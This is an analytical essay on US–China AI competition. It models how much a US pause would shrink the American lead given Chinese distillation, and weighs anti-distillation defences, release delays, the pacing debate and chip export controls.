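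GPT-4 is the closest thing to a test of whether being ahead makes a developer faster. OpenAI had the best model for almost a year and still lost its lead, so whatever it gained from customers and income was not enough to keep it in front. But AI did little AI research in 2023, so the research loop, which accounts for nearly all the extreme results in Sytsma's model, had hardly begun.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another, but the United States has kept its lead over other countries. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, according to Epoch AI. American companies can buy the same advanced chips, raise money from the same investors and hire one another's staff, so one that falls behind can often recover. Export controls and distance make some of these things harder for Chinese companies.

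The quick spread of discoveries among American companies keeps them close together, but it could also help the United States as a whole pull ahead. If a discovery spreads among American companies within weeks but takes months to reach China, every American company benefits from it before Chinese companies do, though none would gain a lasting lead over the others. So far, however, the Chinese lag has not steadily lengthened, which it would have if the American lead were compounding in time as well as in capability.

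## Slowing the leader compared with slowing the follower

A follower learns much more from the leader than the leader learns from the follower. If the leader slows down, the follower soon has less to copy and may slow down too, whereas the leader carries on as before if the follower slows down. A six-month pause in the United States may therefore shrink the American lead by less than a six-month setback in China would extend it.

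### A seven-month lag and a six-month stop

Suppose the follower trails by seven months, the average for Chinese models, and the leader then stops for six months. The lag and Gan's catch-up time differ while the leader is stopped, so the figures below give the gap in months of progress at the leader's normal pace.

A rival that relies only on its own research keeps advancing while the leader is stopped. It is one month behind when the leader restarts and stays that far behind afterward.

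A pure imitator repeats whatever the leader did seven months earlier, so F(t) = L(t − 7). It also closes to within one month of the leader, because it keeps copying the leader's earlier work during the stop. A month after the stop ends, it reaches the level at which the leader stopped. It then has nothing new to copy for six months while the leader advances, so the gap grows back to seven months.

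If half of the follower's progress comes from its own research and half from copying, it advances at full speed until the seventh month, then at half speed for six months, and ends four months behind the leader. In general, if a share s of its progress is its own, a six-month stop by the leader leaves a gap of 7 − 6s months. The table compares this with a six-month stop by the follower, assuming the follower can later copy the results it missed.

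| Source of the follower's progress | Leader stops: final gap | Leader stops: delay to follower | Follower stops: final gap | Follower stops: delay to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All its own research | 1 month | None | 13 months | 6 months |
| Half copied | 4 months | 3 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| All copied | 7 months | 6 months | 7 months | None |

Stopping a pure imitator gives the leader no lasting advantage, because the imitator can still copy the leader's work when it resumes. Only slowing the leader can delay the imitator permanently.

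All three followers are one month behind when the leader restarts. A government that watched its lead shrink during a six-month pause would therefore not learn how much the follower depended on copying until after the pause ended.

If the leader stopped for twelve months, the independent rival would end five months ahead. The pure imitator would draw level and wait for the leader to resume. The follower that copies half would be ahead for ten months, by up to two and a half months, before the leader overtook it again. Losing the lead temporarily could matter a great deal if the follower used those months to do lasting harm.

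These examples assume that copying works equally well however far behind the follower is. If copying helps less as the gap narrows, as in the earlier catch-up equation, a follower that only copies would still be three months behind after a six-month stop. Hindustan Times compares such a follower to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

### How much China depends on American work

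In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The first figure relies mainly on Epoch AI's measurements. The difference comes largely from IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about half of the lead that American compute should produce, or about 6.5 months. IFP based this share on evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1.

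In ChinaTalk's view, the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, partly because followers can buy training data and simulated tasks far more cheaply months after American laboratories paid high prices for them.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Saif Khan, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has written for IFP, and his organisation is affiliated with it, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

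The experiments are hard to convert into months. In one that Hindustan Times describes, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can help a weak model a lot, but not how much a large Chinese model gains from copying an American one that is only slightly better. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven, with large gains in some abilities, and that most distillation is routine processing of existing data.

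Some of what IFP attributes to distillation might instead come from Chinese developers using their chips more efficiently. Fortune (2025) reported that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuinely new". ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much, since laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

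The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that such a steady lag of a few months is evidence of copying because it fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But two developers that never copied each other would also stay the same number of months apart if they moved along the same path, so the steady lag is compatible with heavy copying but doesn't prove it.

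The lead left after a pause also depends on whether distillation recovers half of any lead or a fixed 6.5 months. The two are the same when compute alone would give a 13-month lead. Suppose a pause reduces that underlying lead to seven months. If distillation recovers half, the United States keeps a 3.5-month lead, close to the result for the follower that copies half. If distillation recovers 6.5 months, the United States keeps only two weeks. The evidence so far doesn't show which is correct, and copying probably becomes less useful as the follower gets closer.

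### What defences against distillation change

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse, which makes failed attempts expensive. Anthropic told Hindustan Times that the measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

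Those figures measure how much data leaks, and a 90% fall in data may reduce its value by less than 90%, because distillers may keep the most useful examples. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, customers can still see the code a model writes and the tests it runs, and Chinese developers can train on those without seeing any reasoning. They also seem to have copied more in programming than in any other area. In Anthropic's February disclosure, about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges came from a campaign by the developer MiniMax that focused on programming by AI agents.

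Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. That incentive is strong for developers short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay for an expensive answer once and train on it repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

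Successful defences against distillation would eventually lengthen China's lag towards 13 months, but China would then depend less on American progress and would slow down less if the United States paused. Even so, the defences would leave the United States with a larger lead after a pause. On IFP's numbers, a six-month pause would leave it about seven months ahead of a rival that no longer copied anything, compared with 3.5 months ahead of one that still recovered half of the lead. The lag would take time to grow, however, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already copied.

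Followers might also use copied models for their own research. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If such models become good enough at research, a developer that starts as an imitator could keep advancing after the leader stops.

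Some Chinese executives want to make this change deliberately. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has other income, while most smaller laboratories need competitive models to raise money.

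### Restricted inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow AI. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use for development, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so cutting compute reduces capability less than proportionally. China is also short of chips and would have less American progress to copy.

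For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that would apply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% could go to improving capabilities, and AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would contribute as much as another 5%.

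If companies now use half of their compute for development, a fall to an effective 10% would be a fivefold reduction, which would set them back about 7.5 months at IFP's rate. That would leave 5.5 months of the 13-month lead that compute should provide, before accounting for distillation. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion, although distillation could close half of that remaining lead.

The weakness of this scenario is that restrictions may last. If a rule halves the leader's pace indefinitely, an independent rival that starts seven months behind catches up after 14 months. A rival that gets half of its progress by copying the leader takes 21 months. A pure imitator never catches up, because its own pace also halves after seven months. The case for restricting inputs without an agreement with China is therefore much stronger if the restrictions are temporary, unless China copies nearly everything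 or restricts its own developers too.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. Suppose the leader used to release each model as soon as it was developed and now holds each one back for six months. The table shows the eventual gap between the follower's models and the leader's best public and best internal models.

| Source of the follower's progress | Behind the leader's public models | Behind the leader's internal models |
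|---|---|---|
| All its own research | 1 month | 7 months |
| Half copied | 4 months | 10 months |
| All copied | 7 months | 13 months |

A release delay never shrinks the true lead, and it widens the lead if the follower learns from public models. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that release delays would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. But the United States could look worse in public comparisons while its real position improved, which might create pressure to end the policy.

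Release delays do nothing to stop theft from inside the company or the movement of staff. The developer also gives up sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors. More seriously, the policy gives a company longer to use a model for its own research before outsiders have seen it, and doesn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities. AI Futures Project wants outsiders to see a model before the company uses it for research, and suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

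### The debate over pacing

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the United States slowed down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first. His argument assumes that China's pace does not depend on American progress. If China needs American models to keep its present pace, the United States could stop for longer than its measured lead before China passed it.

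AI Futures Project puts the present lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies Chinese developers would progress at between a third and two thirds of their normal pace. The one-year estimate is a judgement with no published calculation, but it is close to the 13 months that IFP's compute estimate implies for a follower relying on its own resources.

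AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The government would have to notice early, because American developers would need months to train new models, but Chinese developers might keep their best models private. Another argument for slowing down is that American companies can't yet protect their models against a foreign state, so racing ahead could give China powerful models almost as soon as the United States had them. Slowing down while improving security might give the United States a larger lead later.

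China might also slow its own developers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators prepared rules for generative AI. This shows that Beijing can delay releases. But the rules mainly concerned political and social content, so the episode doesn't show that Beijing would delay releases because of the risks that worry Amodei. Both governments rejected Amodei's proposal. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst on the podcast, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

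Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough for the United States to start pacing. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody gave her a clear answer. She argues that many people treat any Chinese advantage as a sign that China will win. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use most of that power for computing.

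Qian's evidence about motives comes largely from conversations and public debate. Caution about the lead can also be reasonable, since a measured lead of seven months could be wrong by several months, and a government might want a margin for that error. But this reasoning leads to a specific margin, and Qian didn't find one. If policymakers never name a margin, they can use every increase in the lead as a reason to keep building it.

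Others oppose any slowdown. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a January 2025 newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen opposed safety regulation on similar grounds. Sacks said that "every month counts" because the American lead was so short.

Their argument depends on China continuing to advance at about its present speed when the United States slows down. This assumption fits poorly with the claim that China stays close only by copying, which American security agencies and many supporters of tighter restrictions also make. Both views could still be right if Chinese developers switched quickly to their own research. ByteDance's experience suggests that this switch has drawbacks, at least at first.

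In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks, but they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They consider slowing China worthwhile whether or not the United States later slows itself.

### Slowing China through chip controls

Chip controls act on a different source of Chinese progress, the supply of chips. A developer needs enough of them to train a large new model, even though it can copy an old American one at any time. Controls can therefore slow even a follower that copies its methods, and they can lower its growth rate for as long as they remain effective. They may also help the leader slightly because, as 80,000 Hours points out, American companies are short of chips too and would buy many of those that China couldn't.

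Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. To explain how DeepSeek produced such a good model under export controls, Amodei told ChinaTalk that commentators had mistaken a continuing fall in the cost of AI for a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

Timing is another explanation. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded around the start of 2025, researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that controls began only in 2022 and at first let Nvidia sell China chips about as good as the restricted ones. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought 20,000 advanced chips before the rules tightened. Controls limit the supply of new chips, so a developer with a stockpile can train competitive models until the next generation of models needs more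 chips than the developer has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point, that controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run.

Even leaky controls raise costs. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits the restrictions with helping produce the seven-month American lead. That is plausible, but American companies also started earlier and have more money, so one can't tell from the size of the lead how much of it the controls caused.

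When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, which became one of their main ways around US export controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that practice by requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

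The first signs of delay came within days. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter said the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its model training would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

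These reports support the case for controls, but they are mostly forecasts. The accounts of Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed people, and VOA's account partly repeats the same Reuters reporting. The rule also can't have caused all of Z.ai's delay, because GLM-5.5 was due in the month the rule took effect. One of the sources attributed part of the delay to better defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences have the more immediate effect, since developers use distilled data to refine existing models. Restrictions on compute matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

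The immediate loss to China as a whole may be modest. According to IFP, rented overseas computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. At IFP's rate of 3.3 months per doubling, losing all the rented compute would add about 1.4 months to the lag, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to 2.8 months. The effect would vary by company, since Moonshot relies heavily on overseas providers, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles.

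Slower growth would have the larger effect. If the intervals between Moonshot's major releases doubled and each model improved by as much as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind its old schedule each year.

### Whether controls speed up domestic substitutes

Opponents of export controls on chips argue that they give China a stronger reason to make its own. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024) called the controls counterproductive because they had spurred China to develop its domestic industry. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that scarce compute had also pushed Chinese laboratories to design models that need less of it. American companies can adopt some of those designs, but China may gain more from them because its chips are scarcer.

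Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concludes that the United States should sell China more chips and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His company would profit from those sales, and Beijing's behaviour also weakens his argument. In January 2026, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing effectively blocked imports to protect demand for domestic chips. China evidently wants substitutes even when it can buy American products, though earlier controls may have strengthened that wish.

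China's chipmakers still have serious problems. According to Hindustan Times, the memory manufacturer CXMT has begun making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Khan's organisation projects that if foreign companies stopped selling chipmaking tools to China now, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The projection assumes that other countries cooperate and that China doesn't develop adequate tools itself. Such a shortfall would make substitution much harder.

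Even if the objection is right about incentives, the controls could give the United States a useful lead for years. Suppose they cut China's compute to a quarter of what it would otherwise be but make its supply grow 20% faster each year. China would need 7.6 years to catch up to the compute it would have had without controls, or 3.4 years if its supply grew 50% faster. After that, it would have more compute than if the controls had never been imposed.

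Supporters therefore rely on substitution taking longer than the period when a lead matters most. Amodei expects that period to end by 2030. Someone who expects important advances to continue for decades has more reason to worry about strengthening that industry.

Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If it can, and Huawei can make enough chips, the new rule may only delay China temporarily instead of lastingly slowing its pace.
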